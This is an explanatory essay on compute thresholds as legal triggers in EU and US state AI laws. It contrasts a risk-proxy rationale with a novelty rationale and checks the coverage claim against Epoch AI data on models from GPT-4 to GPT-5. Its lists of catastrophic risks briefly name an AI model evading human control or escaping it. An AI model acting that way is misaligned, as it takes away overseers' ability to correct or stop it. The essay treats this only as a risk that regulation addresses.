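# Training compute as a marker of unprecedented AI capability: the novelty argument for compute triggers in AI regulation

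## Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, several governments have used this number to decide which models and companies have special legal duties. A legal rule that imposes duties once a model's training compute passes a stated amount is called a compute trigger. The European Union sets the threshold for general-purpose models (models that can take on many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26.

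President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first legal compute trigger, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-review article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which included a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed the bill.

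### Counting the operations

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. Nearly all of these are floating-point operations, which are arithmetic on numbers stored as a string of digits plus an exponent. Training compute is usually measured in these operations, each of which is one FLOP.

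FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo and colleagues liken FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s its speed. Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds in both units. One applied to the operations used to train a model, and the other to a computing cluster's capacity per second, which someone could exceed without training anything.

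A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, from the hardware it plans to use:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend some of their time waiting for data or for one another. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the simplest case: one Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. For something closer to a real run, take 10,000 of these chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent:

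10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That run ends just above the EU's line. The same cluster would need about two and a half years to reach 10^26.

Training compute can also be estimated from a model's parameter count and the size of its training data. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12, which is again about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Companies have these figures early because they have to budget for the run. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They call their assumed rental price optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and all experiments before the final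 run.

Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reports that EU regulators accept estimates by either method if they fall within a 30 per cent margin of error. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, 30 per cent is about ten weeks of growth, so an error of this size matters little except to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

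Deciding which operations to count is harder. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Post-training includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scored well in the model's attempts. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that researchers had fitted the known scaling laws to pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to it (14 per cent in the largest case they knew, excluding one small robotics model). Re-measuring every fine-tuned version would also burden many downstream companies.

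Legislators instead chose to count more than the original training run. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. The EU even counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU Clarifies AI Model Thresholds in New Regulatory Guidelines*. The legislators' choice looks better now than it did in 2024, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so an operation in post-training may not improve a model by the same amount as one in the original run.

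### What a scaling law predicts

A count of operations would be no use to a regulator without some link to what the model can do. Scaling laws supply the first part of that link. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss of each, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, and a power law describes the curve well:

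L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past runs. If b is 0.05 (an illustrative value), ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. The gain is modest but regular, so a developer can forecast the loss of a very large run from a series of small ones.

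A model's usefulness and danger depend on the tasks it can perform. Lower loss tends to go with better task performance, but Heim and Koessler stress that this link is much less even than the one between compute and loss. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until further scaling reversed the trend. Other abilities seem to arrive suddenly, partly because of how people measure them. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the task in 11 per cent of attempts; at 95 per cent per step, it completes 60 per cent. Gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore produce a sharp rise in the completion rate, and that rise still matters to a regulator concerned with whether the model can finish the task.

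The third link, from capability to risk, depends heavily on things outside the model: who wants to misuse it, whether it helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Because the links from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk are all imprecise, Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk". They add that scaling laws are patterns in past data, and that a new way of building AI could weaken them.

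### Filters and safeguards

A compute trigger is a rule that joins a threshold to a duty. The threshold is a number, such as 10^26 FLOP, and the duty is what a developer must do once above it, such as report an accident or publish a safety plan. It helps to distinguish the two because laws with the same threshold can impose quite different duties, and a critic who thinks the number is wrong may not object to the duty.

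A compute trigger can serve two purposes. It can select a small group of models for closer examination, in which the developer notifies an agency, tests the model and reports the results. Or it can determine which safeguards a model must have. For example, a rule against publishing the parameters of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would impose that restriction based on compute alone, regardless of test results.

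Heim and Koessler defend compute triggers as a filter for choosing which models to examine, but mostly reject them as a way to choose safeguards, for which they prefer capability thresholds (levels of measured ability). They argue that cruder measures should trigger less expensive and less final duties. Examining a harmless model costs its developer some money for tests and paperwork, while a safeguard rule that covers the same model leaves a restriction in place for no benefit. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the compute threshold as a prompt for further scrutiny.

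Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its systemic risks. The user count only selects platforms for assessment and isn't evidence of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does.

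Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the separation has a gap, because some precautions cannot wait for test results. A thief can steal a model during training, before anyone has a finished version to evaluate, so a duty to secure the computers has to rest on something known in advance, such as planned compute. Heim and Koessler accept a few such precautions, provided developers may drop them if later tests show they are unnecessary.

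### The triggers now on the books

The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP, along with the ability to generate language or images, among other outputs, to identify general-purpose models. Heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the AI Act presumes a model above this level carries "systemic risk", and that the provider can contest the finding. The burden of argument therefore falls on the provider. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk on other grounds, such as the size of its data set.

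The three American states copied much of their wording from one another. SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, all define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Although "frontier" ordinarily refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the statutory definition includes no test of capability. A developer cannot escape the label by showing that its model is harmless.

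All three states then divide frontier developers by revenue. Every frontier developer has the lighter duties, and those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, also have the heavier ones. New York's original act defined large developers by compute, but an amendment substituted revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and still have only the lighter duties.

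Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and its amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it was the first state to require outside safety audits. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

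| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Notify the government of training; report on the security of the model's parameters; share results of red-teaming (testers' attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Heim and Koessler; Pistillo and colleagues |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (rebuttable presumption of systemic risk) | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | Heim and Koessler; Mondaq; PPC Land |
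| California SB 53 | 10^26 | All: transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Over $500 million revenue: publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement with the state | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
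| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also undergo a yearly independent audit | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |

Most of these duties fit the filter model. SB 53, for instance, leaves each large developer to define the capability levels at which its models could pose a catastrophic risk, and to apply mitigations based on its own assessments. Passing 10^26 FLOP brings the company into the scheme, and the company then largely chooses its own safeguards. The EU's cybersecurity duty is closer to a safeguard triggered directly by the compute threshold. The state laws also apply before a model exists, because their definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun a training run and intends to pass 10^26 FLOP.

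Congress has enacted nothing comparable. On 2 December 2026, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as still moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would adopt the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

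The laws do not make clear what the compute threshold is meant to detect. The EU ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model qualifies by comparison with others. California's legislators wrote of a need to "track the frontier" of research. Yet the catastrophic risks in SB 53 are all foreseeable ones on a short list: expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision; and a model's escape from control. To count, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A developer that reports 10^26 operations might have a model likely to pose one of these known dangers, or a model able to do things that no earlier model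 could.

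## The argument from novelty and how it differs from the argument from risk

People defend compute triggers on two grounds. The risk-proxy argument is that more training compute means more of a known kind of risk, so a very large training run deserves attention for the same reason as a very large store of chemicals. The novelty argument is that such a run deserves attention because it may produce a model with abilities nobody has seen before, whose dangers nobody yet knows. Both arguments can support the same threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, and most writers use both without separating them. But they rely on different evidence, and for some models they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model deserves attention.

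### The four premises

Set out in steps, the novelty argument runs as follows:

1. The models above the threshold include the most capable ones.
2. New dangers appear first in those models, and nobody can reliably predict them.
3. No capability test can pick the models out in advance, because the tests do not yet exist.
4. Under that ignorance, limited duties, such as notifying a regulator and examining the model, are worth their cost.

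Therefore, the law should use training compute to decide which models to scrutinise.

Each premise rules out an alternative way of writing the law. If the most capable models did not need the largest runs, a compute trigger would pick out the wrong models. If people could predict the dangers, legislators could list them and the levels at which they arise. If regulators had a good enough test, they would use it instead of compute. If the duties were ruinously expensive, it might be better to wait for evidence of harm.

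The word "include" makes the first premise easy to satisfy. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would also include the most capable models, along with many ordinary ones. Pistillo and colleagues report more than 200 models above that threshold, up from two in 2017. The premise about cost keeps the threshold high, because each ordinary model above it adds testing and paperwork, and examining that model is unlikely to reveal anything new.

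The argument concludes only that scrutiny is warranted, because its premises support little more. None of them implies that a particular model is dangerous. Someone who wanted to forbid the release of every model above 10^26 FLOP would need a further premise about how likely or how bad the harm is.

### Where the argument comes from

No single text lays the argument out this way, but much of it goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks.) They chose "could" over "do" because many of the practices they propose apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They also thought that no deployed model had yet reached the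 level of danger they had in mind, so a definition based on known danger would have covered no deployed model. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might reach that level. As a first way to identify those models, they suggested checking for a very large amount of training compute, perhaps more than anyone had yet used, which they put at 10^26 FLOP.

Some of the paper's contributors preferred to leave danger out of the definition and describe frontier development as work aimed at "novel and broad AI capabilities", such as training any model with more compute than was used for the systems already deployed. This is very nearly the pure novelty argument. Its practical advantage is that a regulator could tell whether the rules applied to a project without first estimating how dangerous the result would be. The paper kept danger in its main definition to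 connect the rules clearly to public safety.

Heim and Koessler turned the idea into a way of placing thresholds. They sorted models into three tiers by their distance from the frontier, with figures for mid-2024:

| Tier | Training compute in mid-2024 | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | Models may have unprecedented dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict; governments get an early view of what is coming |
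| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Models may already show warning signs; governments can check companies' claims that their models are safe |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Some uncertainty remains about what these models can do, so including them leaves a margin of safety |

Heim and Koessler use the novelty argument to explain why models above the frontier are the most important to include at any given time. They include models at the frontier for different reasons, namely to look for warning signs and to check companies' safety claims. A warning sign is evidence about a danger someone has already described, and checking safety claims means checking answers to questions people already know how to ask. They placed Executive Order 14110's threshold above the frontier because no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024, and they placed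 the EU law's threshold at the frontier.

The EU AI Act's test for high-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), combines the two ideas. It covers models that exceed the most advanced ones, and so do something new, as well as models that only match them and do not. The definition names no particular danger, and a recital (an explanatory note) in *AI Act Documents* adds that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. Both points fit the novelty argument well.

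Heim and Koessler read Article 3(64) as referring to a group of models that changes over time, since the legislators would otherwise have fixed a date for the comparison. The British government's revised definition of frontier AI makes it clearer that the models it covers also change. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the 2023 version referred to "today's most advanced models", and the 2024 version dropped the word "today's".

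The most direct public defence came in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, presents compute thresholds as a way to catch "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that models lack today but may soon develop, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The article predicts that such capabilities will appear first in models trained with an unprecedented amount of compute, because the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most.

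Under the proposal in Transformer, regulators would set the threshold above the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and below the compute expected for its successor, GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the threshold for a list of dangerous capabilities, and regulators would base any restrictions on the results. If testing revealed nothing dangerous, regulators would raise the threshold and repeat the process. The author thought this was practical because models tended to arrive in waves, with several companies reaching similar capabilities using similar compute, so one number could separate one generation from the next.

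### How writers combine it with the risk-proxy argument

Koessler and colleagues present the risk-proxy argument almost entirely on its own. They argue that compute tracks risk to some degree because more compute has produced more capable models, and many capabilities can be used for both good and harm. Heim and Koessler add a second link between compute and risk. More capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure such as biased output affects more people. This link doesn't depend on new abilities, since it holds even for a very popular model with familiar faults.

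Most of the other texts combine the arguments. Pistillo and colleagues list the correlation between compute and "capabilities and thus risk" among the advantages of a threshold, and also warn that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has observed in existing ones. Heim and Koessler call the link with risk the most important feature of training compute, and then rank models above the frontier first because they are unprecedented. Even Anderljung and colleagues rely on a correlation when they offer 10^26 FLOP as a possible legal threshold. They argue that models trained with more compute have broader and deeper capabilities, so they are more likely to have dangerous ones.

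In 2023 and 2024 there was little reason to distinguish the argument from novelty from the argument from risk. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and they knew of no model above 10^26. A model above 10^26 would probably have been the most capable in existence and would certainly have been one of the least studied. The two arguments diverge only after many models have passed a threshold.

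It is tempting to reply that the novelty argument is just a risk-proxy argument with an extra step. Compute indicates novelty, and novelty raises the chance of some unknown harm. In a loose sense this is right, since nobody would regulate novelty that carried no risk. But the two arguments lead to different rules, which can be written side by side, with C as the model's training compute:

risk-proxy argument: scrutinise the model if C > T

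novelty argument: scrutinise the model if C > k × S

Here T is the amount of compute at which a known danger becomes serious, S is the compute of the largest model that people have already studied well, and k is a safety margin of 1 or more. T depends on facts about the danger, including how well society can defend against it, while S depends only on what people have built and examined so far. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP was at the frontier of training compute in 2017 but was one among hundreds a few years later, so it had lost most of its novelty even though its capabilities had not changed.

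A regulator can reasonably use both arguments to support one rule, but a defender of the rule shouldn't answer objections to one argument by switching to the other. If a critic objects that nobody has shown models above 10^26 FLOP to be dangerous, the defender may reply that such models are unprecedented. If the critic later objects that these models have become ordinary, the defender may reply that more compute means more risk. Either reply could be correct, but each needs its own evidence.

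### Anticipated and unforeseen risks

Writers on AI use "unexpected" for two different things. An anticipated risk is a danger that people have already described but have not found in any existing model. An unforeseen risk is one that nobody has described, so nobody can have written a test for it yet. When a model suddenly does well on an arithmetic test, only the timing surprises its developers, because the test already existed.

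Most of the dangers discussed in this literature are anticipated ones. Anderljung and colleagues give four examples: helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. All four had been described before any model could do them to the degree the paper meant. The same is true of the risks that California's legislators wrote into SB 53. Yet Anderljung and colleagues also argue that safeguards should be able to deal with unknown dangerous capabilities as well as known ones, and that nobody could test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform.

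The novelty argument therefore has a weaker form, about anticipated risks, and a stronger form, about unforeseen ones. The premise about tests means something different in each.

People can write a test for a risk they anticipate, but before training there is no model to run it on, and Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to tell from the plan for a model whether it would be dangerous. After training, the obstacle is cost. The Transformer article estimates that testing every new model would mean thousands of evaluations on models with no foreseeable danger. So in the weaker form of the novelty argument, compute determines who must run tests that already exist or could soon exist. This form is close to the risk-proxy argument, because it names the danger and assumes that more compute brings it closer. The difference is that no model has yet shown the danger, so there are no data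 on how much compute it takes, and a regulator can only set the threshold just above the models that people have already tested.

For an unforeseen risk, the premise about tests holds in full, both before and after training. The risk can't be estimated either. Koessler and colleagues define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm, and a regulator who wants to limit it must first decide which scenarios to include. American aviation rules can require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, because engineers can describe such failures. But nobody can assign a probability to a scenario that nobody has thought of, so the risk-proxy argument does not apply to unforeseen risks. That leaves only the stronger form of the novelty argument.

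Defenders of the stronger form can't point to a particular danger, so they have to argue from the general record of surprises. The stronger form also makes it much less clear what a developer should do, because tests for known dangers would reveal an unknown one only by luck.

A danger first covered by the novelty argument can later come under the risk-proxy argument. Anderljung and colleagues expected that once people had identified dangerous systems, regulators would be able to recognise other training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even runs well short of the state of the art. The danger would then be demonstrated and associated with a rough amount of compute, as the risk-proxy argument requires. A law that began as a precaution against unknown dangers could keep the same wording and compute threshold while its justification changed completely.

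### Three test cases

Suppose nine companies have each trained a model with about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and outside researchers have spent a year or more studying them. A tenth company now trains a similar model. If the researchers found that all nine give real help to cybercriminals, the risk-proxy argument applies to the tenth as strongly as it did to the first. The novelty argument hardly applies, because people already know roughly what such a model can do. If they instead found all nine harmless, neither argument gives much reason to examine the tenth.

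Anderljung and colleagues describe a rule that would cover only models more capable than the best ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and exempt any model that regulators could expect to perform worse. If tests find no severe risk in a model but significant uncertainty remains, they suggest monitoring it carefully for, say, 12 months, after which it could be reclassified as posing no severe risk.

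They also see a weakness in the exemption. A new model may have used no more compute than a safe one and still have a better algorithm or better data, and a regulator would need sensitive technical information to tell an important difference from a trivial one. Nine clean results are also limited evidence that a tenth model is safe. If one in five models of this size had a given danger, and researchers never missed it, the chance of nine models in a row without it would be 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent. The tenth model is much less novel than the first, but still somewhat novel.

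A compute trigger misses a small model with a wholly new ability, whichever of the two arguments justifies the trigger. This is a bigger problem for the novelty argument, because under that argument the trigger is supposed to detect novelty. MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, comes close to being such a model. Pistillo and colleagues recount that when researchers set it to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly.

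Anderljung and colleagues deliberately exclude narrow models like this. Someone who builds a model to find poisons intends the harm or at least foresees it, so legislators can write a specific rule, and courts can more easily hold the developer liable. Executive Order 14110 moved towards such a rule by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This threshold follows the risk-proxy argument because it starts from a named danger. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense, because researchers had not firmly established scaling laws for specialised biological tools. Such tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so the rule would cover many developers.

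This defence works for MegaSyn but not for a small general-purpose model that gained a new ability from a better training method, because nobody would have intended or foreseen the ability and no specific rule would cover it. Anderljung and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that a new model may be risky merely because it differs from known ones. They cite an earlier definition of frontier AI that counts a model as different if its scale, design or mix of capabilities is new. The novelty argument applies to all three. Compute measures only scale, so a law based on novelty also needs a way to cover models that are new in other respects, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model on grounds other than compute.

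Both arguments support scrutiny of the first model trained with ten times more compute than any before it. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler found, a tenfold jump equals about 20 months of the industry's growth. On the risk-proxy argument, a regulator would extend the known trends. If the largest existing models gave slight help with a biological weapon, the new one would probably give more, and testers should start there. But if the trend were shallow, or the largest existing models had shown no danger, the argument would justify only modest concern. On the novelty argument, reassuring results from models trained with a tenth of the compute count for much less, because nobody has studied anything like the new one.

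The novelty argument, unlike the risk-proxy argument, depends on the size of the jump in compute from earlier models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety standards could discourage large jumps, which they would measure as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. If the limit were a threefold increase, for example, a developer would have to train and study at least two intermediate models before reaching ten times the original compute. The final model would be just as large as one trained in a single jump, and just as risky on the risk-proxy argument, but it would differ less from models that had already been studied.

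### Where the recommendations part

The two arguments differ most clearly in how long a duty should last. On the risk-proxy argument, the duty lasts as long as the danger, so it applies to the hundredth model as well as the first. It ends when better defences make the risk small or better evidence shows that it is small. A duty based on novelty should lapse as people learn what models of that size can do, even if some of what they learn is bad. Any danger they find then needs its own rule. This difference also affects where a threshold should be set and whether it should rise or fall.

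The arguments also support different kinds of examination. Both the risk-proxy argument and the weaker form of the novelty argument support testing for named dangers, followed by safeguards if a model fails. More open-ended work is useful against unforeseen risks: letting outside experts probe the model freely, collecting reports of strange incidents, and watching what users discover after release. Anderljung and colleagues recommend all of these and suggest repeating a light risk assessment about every three months, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. These duties make most sense for the few models that differ most from earlier ones.

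The arguments from risk and novelty can call for different evidence when a developer contests its classification. Heim and Koessler suggest that a company could use model evaluations to rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk. This is reasonable if compute serves as a proxy for risk, because a direct measurement should override a crude proxy. It is also reasonable if the law targets anticipated risks and the tests are good. But if the concern is dangers that nobody has described, even a perfect score on every existing test would do little to rebut the presumption. The company would do better to show that its model closely resembles others that people have used and studied for a long time.

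## Whether the largest training runs produce the most capable models

The novelty argument assumes that the models above a compute threshold include the most capable ones (the coverage claim). Critics and defenders often argue about a stronger claim, that ranking models by training compute also ranks them by capability (the ranking claim). One small model that beats a larger one is a counterexample to the ranking claim, but only a model that is both below the threshold and among the most capable in the world would refute the coverage claim.

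A compute trigger needs only the coverage claim. If ten models lie above 10^25 FLOP and the best of them used the least compute of the ten, the ranking is badly wrong, but the regulator still examines the best model. Whether the coverage claim is true depends on where the threshold is:

coverage = record-setting models above the threshold ÷ all record-setting models

Lowering the threshold can only raise this share, so the claim needs a separate test at each of the two main thresholds in current law, 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in US states.

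### The record up to GPT-5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, publishes its own estimates of training compute next to scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It grades its confidence in each compute estimate. The index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on this scale.

| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
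|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | likely | 145.3 |
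| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | likely | 145.1 |

These figures show that the largest training runs do not always produce the most capable models. Grok 3 came out a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored lower, although xAI had used more than ten times as much compute to train it. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the compute.

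Compute still predicts capability when a developer otherwise builds its models the same way. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow looked at the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. He extended their trend to GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 performed as well as the trend predicted, or better, but models built in other ways surpassed it.

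The coverage claim holds up better at 10^25. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, all state of the art when they appeared, are above that line. The models in the table below it are all Chinese, and Epoch finds that every model to top its index since 2023 came from the United States. In July 2025, however, Qwen3-235B Thinking scored only about two points less than Grok 4 while using about a hundredth of the compute. That gap is within the uncertainty of the scores, and a slightly better model from Alibaba would have been a counterexample.

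The coverage claim looks false for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP during most of this period. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which means less than about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's o1 came out in those years, so it probably used less than that too. Epoch reports that o1 led the index for a little over three months, longer than any model except GPT-4, which led for about a year.

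GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer's most capable model not coming from its largest training run. Each earlier numbered GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, but Epoch thinks it probably used less than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 had ten times the compute of GPT-4, it took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5 beat it at coding and search with about a third of that. Had California's SB 53 been in force in August 2025, OpenAI would probably have counted as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5. But the duty to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model would not have applied to GPT-5, OpenAI's best model, because its training compute was below the law's threshold.

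The very large runs produced weaker results. Grok 3 was behind its rivals on release. Grok 4 took the highest score in Epoch's table, but its lead over OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8, was well within the uncertainty of the scores, and GPT-5 passed it a month later. The defence of compute thresholds published in Transformer in October 2024 relied on the leading language models being those with the most training compute, which was true at the time but stopped being true within a year.

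None of this is certain. Epoch calls GPT-5's figure speculative, and if the true number were just over 50 per cent higher, the model would lie above the American threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure would have to be too low by a factor of three for that model to cross it. Epoch's table gives no compute figure for most closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) from late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 that November. No published estimate has been found for a closed frontier model of 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but there is still no public figure to test Epoch's forecast that it would use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Regulators do not have independent figures either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that they rely on what companies report, and that neither the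 EU, the US nor the UK has set up a technical means of verifying it.

A legislature can cover more models by setting a lower compute threshold, but very few of those models will ever have been the most capable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024. A model typically holds the lead for seven weeks, which works out to about seven leaders a year. A higher threshold, however, can exclude highly capable models. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which on Epoch's estimates would have removed GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 from the presumption of systemic risk.

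### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker made many of the objections to compute thresholds a year before GPT-5. She was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, and had co-written Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 paper, which suggested 10^26 FLOP as a first filter. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler agree that she raises real difficulties, but think she misjudges what a threshold is for and describes the existing laws inaccurately.

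Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years.

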